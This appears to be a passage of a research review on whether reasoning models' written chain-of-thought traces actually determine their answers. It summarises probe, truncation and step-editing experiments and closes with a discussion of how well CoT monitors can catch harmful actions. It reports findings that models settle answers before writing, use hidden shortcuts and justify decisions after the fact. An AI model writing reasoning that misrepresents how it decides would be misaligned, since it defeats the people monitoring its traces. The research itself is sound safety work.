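Such a model could still write a trace of about the right length. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod (2025) trained small transformers on the written steps of A\*, an algorithm that finds a path through a maze. The number of steps A\* takes measures exactly how hard each maze is. On unfamiliar kinds of maze, the models' trace lengths matched this number only loosely, and mainly when the mazes resembled the training data. Palod concludes that the models were approximately recalling traces rather than adapting their work to the maze.

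These models were small and learned by imitation, so the result may not carry over to larger models trained with rewards to reason. Hu and Wang cite a related experiment in which models that imitated a reasoning model's traces matched human response times with an average correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the original model. The imitators had learned to write long traces, but they had not learned as well when to write them.

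A model may also have memorised the answers. Arthur took the abductive questions from a public collection and can't rule out that models saw them in training. Arthur's main argument against memorisation is that the models tended to fail on the same questions as people. People were right 82.5% of the time on questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, compared with 47.8% on questions it got wrong. This makes it unlikely that the model had memorised the whole set, but it could have memorised some of the answers. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had apparently memorised much of several well-known sets of mathematics problems, including hard ones. Going by human response times, those hard problems would seem to need a lot of computation, but the model could apparently answer them without written reasoning.

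### Using response times in a forecast

People's response times can help predict which kinds of task will get long traces, and trace length can help identify cases worth reviewing. In Davidson's experiment, models made the same choice as the person on 75% to 95% of the pairs they wrote least about, but on only 51% to 63% of those they wrote most about. A moderation team could send the cases with the longest traces to human reviewers without knowing whether the traces affected the models' choices.

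It is harder to predict from a person's response time whether a model needs its trace, because models differ in which problems they can solve without one. Multiplying 4,837 by 629 on paper takes a person a minute or two. Gemma-4-E2B needs a trace to do it, but GPT-5.5 probably doesn't.

Human times are more useful when combined with tests in which a model has to answer immediately, as in the UK AI Security Institute's time horizons. Based on those horizons, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably rely more on its written reasoning than Astra would for a new mathematics problem that takes people ten minutes. This is still a rough guess for a single problem, as Astra's failures on Subramani's longest chain of facts show.

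## Recall questions and multi-step questions: when the answer is known early

Researchers can test whether a model needs a trace by asking it the same questions with and without one. This is a more direct test than looking at the trace's length, which doesn't reveal whether the model needed it. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 such comparisons from 110 papers. Written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. Across all the other categories, average accuracy was 56.1% without a trace and 56.8% with one.

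Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found much the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from written reasoning came from cases with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. An equals sign is a crude marker, but most of the questions it picks out involve calculation. On the rest, models did almost as well when they answered immediately.

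Another of their experiments tested which part of the work models needed to write out. Models first turned a mathematics problem into a short Python program. If they then had to state the program's result immediately, they usually missed most of the benefit of a trace. They did better if they worked through the program step by step, and in most cases better still if a computer ran it. So the trace helped mainly with carrying out steps that depend on earlier results, as the retrieval hypothesis predicts.

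The number of steps alone is a poor guide to whether a trace helps. Questions in the MuSiQue set chain several facts together, yet a trace brought no overall improvement on them. Sprague and colleagues, discussing a similar set, suggest that a trace adds little when each step is simple.

### Three ways to read an answer early

An average gain in accuracy can't show which individual traces mattered. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for the point in each trace where the final answer becomes predictable. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond, which both have four options per question. MMLU-Redux is a version of MMLU with its faulty questions marked, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

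At many points in each trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

- **Activation probe.** A small classifier predicts the answer from the numbers inside one of the model's layers. It combines information from all the tokens so far. A simpler probe that used only the latest token was right just 32% of the time on MMLU, compared with 88% for this one.
- **Forced answer.** The researchers cut the trace short, marked the reasoning as finished and made the model choose an option immediately.
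- **Text monitor.** Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and predicted which option the first model would choose, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no sign. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself.

If the probe or the forced answer is right well before the monitor is, the model has information about its answer that the text does not yet show. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. Goodfire, the company where most of the team works, explains in a shorter account, *Reasoning Theater*, that "performative" doesn't imply deception.

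On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were often right from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy much later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. To measure the difference, Boppana and colleagues smoothed the accuracy curves, compared their slopes in each twentieth of the trace and averaged the differences. If the monitor's accuracy rises from 40% to 95% over a whole trace and the probe's rises from 80% to 95%, the average slopes are 0.55 and 0.15, and the gap is 0.40. On this reading, a gap of 0.417 means the monitor's accuracy rose by about 42 points more than the probe's.

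| Model and test | Gap, probe and monitor | Gap, forced answer and monitor | Tokens saved by stopping early | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The contrast is large for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA is still about half its gap on MMLU. Some of the contrast may come from the probes, which Boppana and colleagues trained on MMLU and then applied to GPQA. But the forced answers, which needed no training, show the same pattern. The measure also compares only the slopes of the probe and monitor curves, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would produce a gap of zero.

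The last two columns show what happened when the researchers stopped a trace as soon as the probe was confident enough (95% for DeepSeek-R1) and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This cut DeepSeek-R1's tokens by two thirds on MMLU, where it lost about 3% of its accuracy, and by a third on GPQA, where it lost none. Even on hard questions, the last part of a trace often seems unnecessary for reaching the answer.

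Traces also differed within MMLU. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had already predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence before the trace began. On a question about the output of a line of Python, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the trace began to discuss how Python 3 differs, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

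Such changes of mind, often marked by "Wait" or "Actually", were rarer in traces where the probe's confidence was high throughout. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, that confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. Changes of mind made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that changes of mind reflect real uncertainty. But they found no reliable tendency for a change of mind to come just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction. At least some of the changes of mind in the high-confidence traces were probably decorative, since the probe's confidence stayed high around them.

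Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over the whole trace, the best probe predicted the final answer to MMLU questions 55% of the time for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), 73% for a larger one (32 billion), and 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself (671 billion). This is probably because larger models have memorised more of the answers, much as Rickard's students had by the end of practice. However, the probes for the smaller models were less stable, which may explain part of the difference.

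### Easy questions or recall questions?

Boppana and colleagues think the two tests differ because MMLU mainly requires recall while GPQA requires several steps of reasoning. But MMLU is also much easier, and perhaps any easy question produces an early answer, whether the model remembers it or quickly works it out. Comparing model sizes doesn't settle this, because a question whose answer a small model hasn't memorised is also harder for that model.

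A clean test would keep the model, the answer format and the difficulty the same, and vary only the number of dependent steps. Difficulty could be matched by how often the model answers correctly without a trace, for example by comparing rare facts it recalls 40% of the time with short calculations it gets right 40% of the time. If the number of steps matters, the calculations should gain more from a trace, and their answers should become readable later. The results should be similar for both kinds of question if only difficulty matters. Gekhman and colleagues recommend using simple and complex versions of the same underlying question. Subramani's questions about the airport in Belgrade have roughly this form, since increasingly long chains lead to the same answer.

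Without such a test, it helps to look at easy questions with several steps and hard questions with only one, the two combinations that MMLU and GPQA leave out.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied easy multi-step questions, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. The models solved nearly all of them. The researchers trained a separate probe for each token position and layer to read the values of A and B. Before Qwen2.5-7B started its trace, the best probe got A right 17.9% of the time, not much better than guessing one of ten digits. Accuracy rose to 97.4% while the model was writing. For B, which takes only one addition, it rose from 50.5% to 100%. When the problem stated a value, as in B = 2, a probe could read it before the trace began.

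Kudo and colleagues found the same pattern in all nine models they tested. The answers became readable late even though the problems were easy, which suggests that the number of steps matters as well as the difficulty. They also replaced some of the model's internal states with states from a different problem. This could change the final answer where the model was writing its steps but not where it was reading the question, so the answer depended on what happened during the trace.

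The model may not have needed the trace, however. Qwen2.5-7B can presumably add 2 and 3 in a single forward pass, but three worked examples in the prompt showed it how to set out the steps, and it seems to have done the sums as it wrote them. A model's answer can therefore depend on the trace because of how the model tends to work, even if the model could have found the answer another way.

### Answers that are readable before the trace begins

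Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found the opposite on several other tasks. They gave five small chat models questions with two possible answers and trained probes on the last token before the trace. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Their results, averaged over the five models, are:

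| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | AUC before the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a statement about history anachronistic? | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models worked out their answers to the logic questions during the trace and had mostly settled their answers to the other questions beforehand. The first two rows and the last fit this well. The sports questions fit less well, because the probe could usually predict the answer but a trace still helped almost as much as it did with logic. To judge whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible, a model needs to recall which sport Mbappe plays and which sport the phrase belongs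 to. It may lean towards an answer from the start and use the trace to correct some of its mistakes.

The pattern also does not hold between models. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from a trace on the logic questions, more than any other model, yet its answers to those questions were also the most predictable before the trace, with an AUC of 0.878. The evidence linking early answers to useless traces therefore comes from comparing only four tasks.

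To test whether the early signal influenced the answer, Cox and colleagues pushed the models' internal states towards the opposite answer. This often changed the answer, and sometimes the trace changed to match. In one case a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the researchers kept pushing until the model had given its answer, so they may have affected the answer directly. Pushing had little effect in the one reasoning model they tried.

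A model's choice of action can also be predictable before it writes its trace. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether reasoning models would call an external tool, in some cases before the models had written any reasoning. Altering the models' internal states changed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the models often justified the new decision in their traces. This matters because a monitor has to catch harmful actions as well as wrong answers.

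### Readable is not the same as settled

A probe can find information about an answer before the model has settled on it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a model must represent any option it is about to mention, even one it later rejects. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and trained probes on the token just before the trace named a wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. Another, trained to identify the final answer from the same token, was right only 22% of the time, close to chance. A probe still couldn't identify the final answer sixteen tokens before the model's conclusion named it, but one token before, a probe was right 86% of the time.

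This doesn't explain away the results on MMLU. Han and colleagues tried the same kind of probe as Boppana and colleagues on Qwen3-8B and could often read the model's final answer before the trace had mentioned any option. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%, so it wasn't just solving the questions. But whether the answer can be read early depends on the model and the probe. When Han and colleagues used a weaker probe on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probe's predictions a quarter of the way through the trace were hardly better than always guessing the most common letter.

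Asking the model directly gives a better idea of whether it has settled on an answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that in written arithmetic, a model's preferred answer usually settles on the correct one only near the end of the trace. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), researchers gave models increasingly long parts of their own traces. In nearly all the models, the probability of the final answer kept rising, which suggests that they were using the text.

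*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a possible exception. On a logic test called ProsQA, a small reasoning model appeared to reach its answers before its long traces ended. One sign was that it gave the same answer in all three attempts on 93% of the questions. This is weak evidence by itself, because a model that was right 97% of the time would repeat most of its answers even if it reached them late.

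### When remembering takes writing

Hard questions about single facts have only one step, but a trace can still help with them. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) compared the same models with an empty trace and with a normal one on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which test factual knowledge, and on MATH, which consists of competition problems.

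| Model | TriviaQA, without and with a trace | Natural Questions, without and with | MATH, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2%, 60.1% | 24.6%, 30.7% | 25.9%, 80.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4%, 55.1% | 23.1%, 28.0% | 71.6%, 85.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8%, 12.7% | 6.8%, 7.4% | 65.5%, 64.9% |

GPT-OSS-20B gained far more in mathematics than in trivia, as the hypothesis predicts, but its gain of 15 points in trivia is still large. Olmo gained about 14 points in both. The MATH results in the last two rows probably understate the need for writing, because a model with an empty trace can still work through a problem in its answer. The model with 1.5 billion parameters most likely did this to solve two thirds of these problems, since GPT-4.1 solved only 20% of Greenblatt's competition problems without writing.

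Gekhman and colleagues found two reasons why a trace helps with recall. First, it gives the model extra processing, which helps even when the trace only repeats "Let me think." Writing that sentence just once helped less, so the gain didn't come merely from switching the model into its reasoning mode. Second, recalling related facts makes the answer easier to find. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it had no trace, but answered correctly when it used a trace to list the kings in order.

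To separate the effect of the facts from that of the extra processing, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such traces, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with its reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of a full trace when a question counted as solved if any of many attempts succeeded. Meaningless text of about the same length helped much less.

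False facts in a trace seem to make a wrong answer more likely. On one set of questions, the model answered correctly 41% of the time when all the facts in its trace were true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. On another set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Hard questions may lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question. A trace written to help with recall can therefore make the answer better or worse.

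One could defend the hypothesis by saying that a model which lists nine kings to reach the tenth is computing through a series of retrievals, but then one can no longer tell from the question whether the model will have to compute. Gekhman and colleagues had 1,000 questions labelled for whether they needed reasoning or several steps, and found no sign that a trace helped more with the complex ones. Few of the questions were complex, so they could have missed a modest difference.

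*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* gives a better idea of which facts need a trace. The researchers checked whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the relevant Wikipedia passage up to the missing name or date. The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but without a trace they couldn't reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them. With a trace, reasoning models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they apparently hadn't stored. The researchers compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

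A trace helped most with rare facts and with questions that reversed the order in which the passage presented a fact. Without a trace, GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the original order and 74% when the question reversed it. A trace reduced this difference from nine points to two. Rickard's students had the same difficulty with reversed problems.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions and found that longer reasoning did not consistently make them more accurate. Some models made up details that supported the answers they were already likely to give. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar limit with meaningless text, which helped on one set of questions up to about 2,000 tokens and then became less useful.

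The multiple-choice format may partly explain why Boppana and colleagues could read the answers to MMLU questions so early, even though recall often benefits from a trace. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that reversed questions were no harder than ordinary ones when models could choose from a list, which suggests that recognising a fact is easier than producing it. An MMLU question lists the correct answer among four options. Without those options, some of the answers might become readable only after the model had written part of its trace.

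## Changing one step of the reasoning to see whether the answer follows

If an answer depends on a trace, changing a step should change the answer. Suppose a model multiplies 4,837 by 629, and someone alters its second partial product from 96,740 to 96,470. A model that adds up the written numbers will get 3,042,203 instead of 3,042,473. If it still gives the right total, it may have retrieved the answer from memory, computed it inside its layers, or detected the error and redone that step in writing. The altered step didn't affect the answer in any of these cases, but in the last one the model was still using its trace.

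### Cutting a trace short and adding mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version of this test. They collected traces, mostly three to six sentences long, from a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, they cut the trace off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer. In the other, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the first model wrote the rest of the trace from there.

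In one question, 30% of the people in an invented country own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. When the altered trace had 20% in place of 24%, the model calculated 6% rather than 7.2%. Because 6% was not among the options, it chose 4.67%.

The last two columns below give the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or added a mistake.

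| Questions | Accuracy without and with a trace | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28%, 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic | 42%, 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU | 68%, 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science | 96%, 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the logic questions, altering the trace often changed the answer, although the trace had hardly improved accuracy. A trace can therefore constrain a model's answer even when the model would be about as accurate without it.

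Lanham and colleagues suspected that the model relied on its trace for tasks it couldn't do without one, so they compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the larger model did. They also tested models on sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Models more often gave the same answer with and without a trace when the sum was easier, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones. This was an early sign that a model's reliance on its trace depends on how hard the task is for that particular model.

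### One altered step and a forced continuation

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this idea on a much larger scale, mainly with Google's Gemma-2-9B. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question with a trace of at least three steps. Jia and Mu keep the question only if the answer is right.
2. They alter one step, about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace.
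3. They delete everything after that step.
4. The model continues from the altered step until it reaches an answer.

In school mathematics, Jia and Mu changed a number or an operator, for example by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. In other subjects, they edited the wording in five ways, including ruling out the correct option and inserting a claim that the answer is clearly B.

Suppose that in the original trace someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, which makes 8, and in the altered version she buys 7 more, which makes 12. Jia and Mu call it bypass if the model continues with 8 apples, self-correction if it points out that the number in the question was 3, and error propagation if it continues with 12 and gets the wrong answer.

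They applied this procedure to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, to MMLU, and to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The results for Gemma come from 21,238 continuations:

| Questions | Accuracy before any edit | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
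| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The division between bypass and self-correction is unreliable. A keyword rule sorted most of the continuations, and another language model sorted the unclear ones. Jia and Mu later had the language model sort all the recoveries again under four differently worded instructions, and the share it labelled bypass ranged from 4% to 89%. Error propagation is easier to identify because the final answer has to be wrong. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed every time about whether the error had propagated.

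The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high because the scoring program misread some correct answers that were words or letters. In a small random sample, the program counted error propagation in 11 of 25 cases from BIG-Bench Hard, but human labelers found it in only 6. They found it in 4 of 27 cases from MMLU and none of 8 from GSM8K. The order of the three sets stays the same, but the gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard may be much smaller than in the table.

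### Separating the task from the edit

GSM8K was both the easiest set and the only one with edits to numbers, so the low rate of propagation could have come from either. Jia and Mu therefore made edits in words on GSM8K, such as a confident claim that the answer is some wrong number. They also made edits to numbers on harder problems, including the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. Errors propagated at these rates:

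| Kind of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers or operators | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors propagated more often on the harder problems with either kind of edit. The size of the change to a number made little difference. Adding one to the number led to an error in 6.1% of cases on GSM8K and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic, while more than doubling it led to an error in 8.6% and 64.5% of cases, respectively.

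Jia and Mu then fitted a statistical model to all 28,584 continuations. They attribute 98.8% of the explained deviance to difficulty, 0.8% to the kind of edit and 0.4% to the combination of the two. Deviance measures how badly a statistical model fits the data, so these are shares of the improvement in fit, not of all the variation. Going by the published rates, difficulty and the kind of edit together removed only about 11% of the total deviance, so most of what decides whether a particular error propagates is still unexplained.

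The kind of edit may still matter, even though difficulty accounted for 98.8%. On multistep arithmetic, edits to numbers propagated more than three times as often as edits in words. In the statistical model, multistep arithmetic was the hardest of four difficulty levels. That level contained only edits to numbers, so the analysis couldn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of edit there. When Jia and Mu merged that level with the rest of BIG-Bench Hard, difficulty still accounted for 97.1%.

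The comparison between MMLU subjects is better evidence, as Jia and Mu say, because every subject had four options and the same kinds of edit. Errors propagated in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%. The rate was 25.0% in anatomy (70% accuracy), 40.7% in formal logic (48%) and 52.2% in college mathematics (36%).

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and showed the same pattern at higher rates. Errors propagated in 12.4% of cases on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. When the edits changed numbers, the rate on multistep arithmetic was about 78%.

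A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 didn't fit the pattern. Its accuracy was 38.5% on GSM8K, 52.4% on MMLU and only 20.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, but errors propagated in just 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of cases. Jia and Mu think that reinforcement learning gave it a habit of checking its work, though this model acquired any such habit by imitation. A simpler explanation may be that Jia and Mu altered only the numbered steps written after the reasoning trace. If the trace was still in the model's context, the model could have taken the answer from there.

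### Retrieval or difficulty?

These results contradict a simple version of the retrieval hypothesis, which predicts that the answer depends on the written steps when a subject requires computation but not when it requires recall. School mathematics requires computation, yet Gemma bypassed 94.5% of the edits. Errors propagated most often in "global facts", an MMLU subject that mostly requires recall. The rate there was 53.7%, though from only 54 continuations. Still, how hard a subject was for Gemma predicted error propagation better than whether the subject required recall or calculation.

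The global facts result is less surprising if Gemma couldn't recall many of the facts with confidence. A model that is unsure of a country's population may accept a figure inserted into its reasoning. Across MMLU, errors propagated in 31.0% of cases when the edit confidently asserted a wrong answer, but in only 8.5% when it contradicted a premise. On factual questions, the test therefore partly measures deference to a claim, which differs from dependence on the steps of a calculation.

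The GSM8K result also depends on what was edited. Of the 2,189 edits to numbers or operators, 1,714 changed only an operator, and 2.6% of those led to an error, compared with 8.6% when Jia and Mu changed a number. If a step reads "5 − 3 = 8" instead of "5 + 3 = 8", the next step can still use the 8.

Comparing subjects of similar difficulty gives a rough test of whether the kind of task also matters. Gemma's accuracy was 70% in anatomy, which is mostly recall, and 67% in high-school physics, which involves more calculation. Errors propagated in 25.0% of cases in anatomy and 35.2% in physics. The retrieval hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but it could be chance, because each subject had fewer than 300 continuations, several of them from the same question.

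*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the kind of task matters. Its questions contained facts about invented words, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. The model had to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each word it reached. The researchers replaced one of these written words with another from which the chain could also continue, so they knew in advance which wrong answer should result. Qwen3-4B gave that answer 88.2% of the time.

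They also left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal states at that step with states from a run in which the step named the other word. This produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they put the same states at a random place. The rate stayed between 75% and 79% whether the chain had two links or six. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68.4% to 29.7% as the chain grew longer, the opposite of what Jia and Mu's results would suggest. The answers clearly depended on the steps here even though the problem was easy, but both models were small and their instructions required them to write out every step.

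One way to reconcile the two studies is to suppose that an altered step changes the answer unless the model reaches the original answer another way. It can recall familiar facts from memory and compute easy sums inside its layers. It can also redo the altered step in writing, which is easy when the result is plainly wrong. An invented word that fits into the chain gives it less reason to check. This explanation is an inference, but it would account for why difficulty matters so much, since a harder problem usually leaves the model fewer other ways to reach the answer.

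### When the model does the work again

The last of these routes is a serious problem for the test, because Gemma still had access to the question after the edit and could write any number of further steps. On the apple problem, it could go back to the 5 and the 3 and add them again. Bypassing one step therefore doesn't show that the model could have answered without writing anything.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, observed this kind of recovery in nine reasoning models. They altered the models' own traces on problems in mathematics, science and logic, for instance by adding a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. The models nearly always recovered, even on logic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They often wrote something like "Wait, no" just after the edit and then returned to the problem. After a wrong step,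 most of the models wrote between 9% and 32% more than in their original traces. If a model gets back to the right answer by writing more, the answer can still depend on the trace as a whole.

Recovery seems to depend mainly on the model that continues the reasoning. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest of the nine models, took over altered traces from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and for 97% of them it usually reached the right answer. The small model did so for only 67% of the altered traces it took over from QwQ-32B. These rates come from problems that all the models had originally solved, so they don't measure recovery on problems at the limit of a model's ability.

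The kind of mistake matters too, even on one set of easy problems. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the start of a correct solution to a GSM8K problem, with one result changed. In one problem, 42 + 14 became 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 without comment and answered 27. Accuracy fell from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B and from 96% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models lost at most 8 points. GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98% without the error and 99% with it.

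Llama lost 35 points here, but in Jia and Mu's experiment on the same set of problems, errors propagated in only 12.4% of its cases. Much of the difference may arise because a wrong result here passes straight into the next step. The models were also continuing a solution they hadn't written, and they may have relied on it more than they would have on their own.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model recovers from an injected error by writing further steps. The test ends the reasoning immediately after the error, so the model has to answer without writing any more. Another version hides the question, leaving the model only the corrupted trace. A model that still answers correctly must have recovered the answer from the trace, because it can't start again from the question.

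Error propagation has a similar problem, since an answer can change for reasons other than the content of the altered step. Jia and Mu don't report a control with harmless edits. They kept only questions that Gemma had first answered correctly, and on BIG-Bench Hard many of those were probably near the limit of its ability, where any disturbance might lead to a mistake. Continuations that ended in an error reused more of the inserted words than continuations that bypassed the edit, which supports their interpretation. But von Recum and colleagues did include harmless edits, and rewording the trace lowered accuracy more consistently than adding a wrong step. The reworded traces contained fewer expressions of doubt, and most models then wrote less.

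### Removing a step instead of changing it

Larger models might behave differently from Gemma and Llama, and Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models, including several from the leading companies. They removed one sentence at a time from a trace, showed the model the question with the remaining sentences, and recorded how often the answer changed. They call this rate necessity, although it measures constraint, because most of the trace is still there. They also showed each sentence alone with the question and recorded how often the model gave its original answer, which they call sufficiency. Their overall score is

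score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

On GSM8K, removing a sentence from the reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini changed the answer 87.5% of the time, and a single sentence on its own recovered the answer 1.7% of the time, so the model scored 0.875 × (1 − 0.017) = 0.86. For GPT-5.4, those rates were 8.8% and 80.3%, giving a score of 0.088 × (1 − 0.803) = 0.02. For Claude Opus 4.6, removing a sentence changed at most 15% of the answers on any of six tasks.

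Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of these models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems makes the steps matter. They note an exception for o4-mini on medical exam questions, where removing a sentence changed only 24% of its answers, compared with 74% to 88% on the other five tasks. They suggest that its medical reasoning was concise and had fewer separate steps. Grok-4's reasoning mode, in contrast, changed its answers most often on the medical questions, at 48%, perhaps because a diagnosis has to combine several findings. Neither the subject nor the type of training alone predicts the result.

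Weaknesses in the measure could explain many of these results. When a sentence is removed, its result often remains in the next one, and the last sentence of a trace usually states the answer. A model could copy the answer from that last sentence whatever else was removed, even if it had originally needed every step to reach that answer. The question also remains in the prompt, so the model may solve it again.

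Kimi-K2.5's results on GSM8K suggest that this happened. Its accuracy was 2% when it had to answer directly and 96% with a trace, but removing a sentence changed only 1.4% of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty infer that the trace helped while the content of its steps was interchangeable. However, Kimi gave its original answer 90.9% of the time when given only the question and one sentence of the trace. Most single sentences can't have contained the answer, so presumably the model was working the problem out again during the test, or something other than a lack of ability lowered its accuracy when it answered directly.

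The high scores are doubtful for a different reason. One task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. Random guessing would match the original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time when it saw one sentence of its trace and the full review. A more likely explanation is that the program extracting the answers often failed to find one and counted this as a change. Basu and Chakraborty had already found such a fault in a task that involved sorting news stories by topic. With the fault corrected, removing a sentence changed Claude's answers 3.5% of the time, down from 73%. If the extraction also failed for o4-mini on most tasks, the medical questions may be an exception only because the program could read those answers.

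The results for models that imitate DeepSeek-R1 are also hard to compare with Jia and Mu's. Basu and Chakraborty report that removing a sentence changed 91% to 93% of two such models' answers on GSM8K. Jia and Mu found that a smaller model of this kind bypassed 83.9% of edits on the same set. The models and edits differ, but such a large gap suggests that the two tests measure different properties. Jia and Mu's figures are easier to interpret because Jia and Mu checked a sample of their labels against human judgement.

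### Is monitoring weakest at both ends?

Jia and Mu think their results create a problem for CoT monitoring on both easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks the trace doesn't determine the answer, so a monitor may flag a mistake that has no effect, or find nothing wrong with the trace when the model used a hidden shortcut. Monitoring would be most needed on hard tasks, because there the trace does determine the answer and the model follows a wrong step to its conclusion. But the monitor would also have the least time to intervene, since it has to catch the mistake before the model commits to an answer.

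The worry about easy tasks is partly justified, because a model may not need to write down its reasoning when a harmful decision takes little of it. But Jia and Mu tested whether the answer follows a step that someone else inserted, not whether the model's own trace describes how it reached the answer. They accept that a model that bypasses a false step may still have described its own reasoning faithfully. And when a model recovers by redoing a step in writing, the monitor can read the new step.

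On hard tasks, the shortage of time is a problem only if the monitor has to interrupt the model mid-trace. A developer can instead let the model finish and have the monitor read the whole trace before releasing the answer or allowing the action. This adds some delay. Otherwise, error propagation is close to what a monitor needs, because the mistake that determines the answer is in the text. The worry is more serious for agents that take in text from tools and documents while they work. Experiments with swapped reasoning test that setting more directly.

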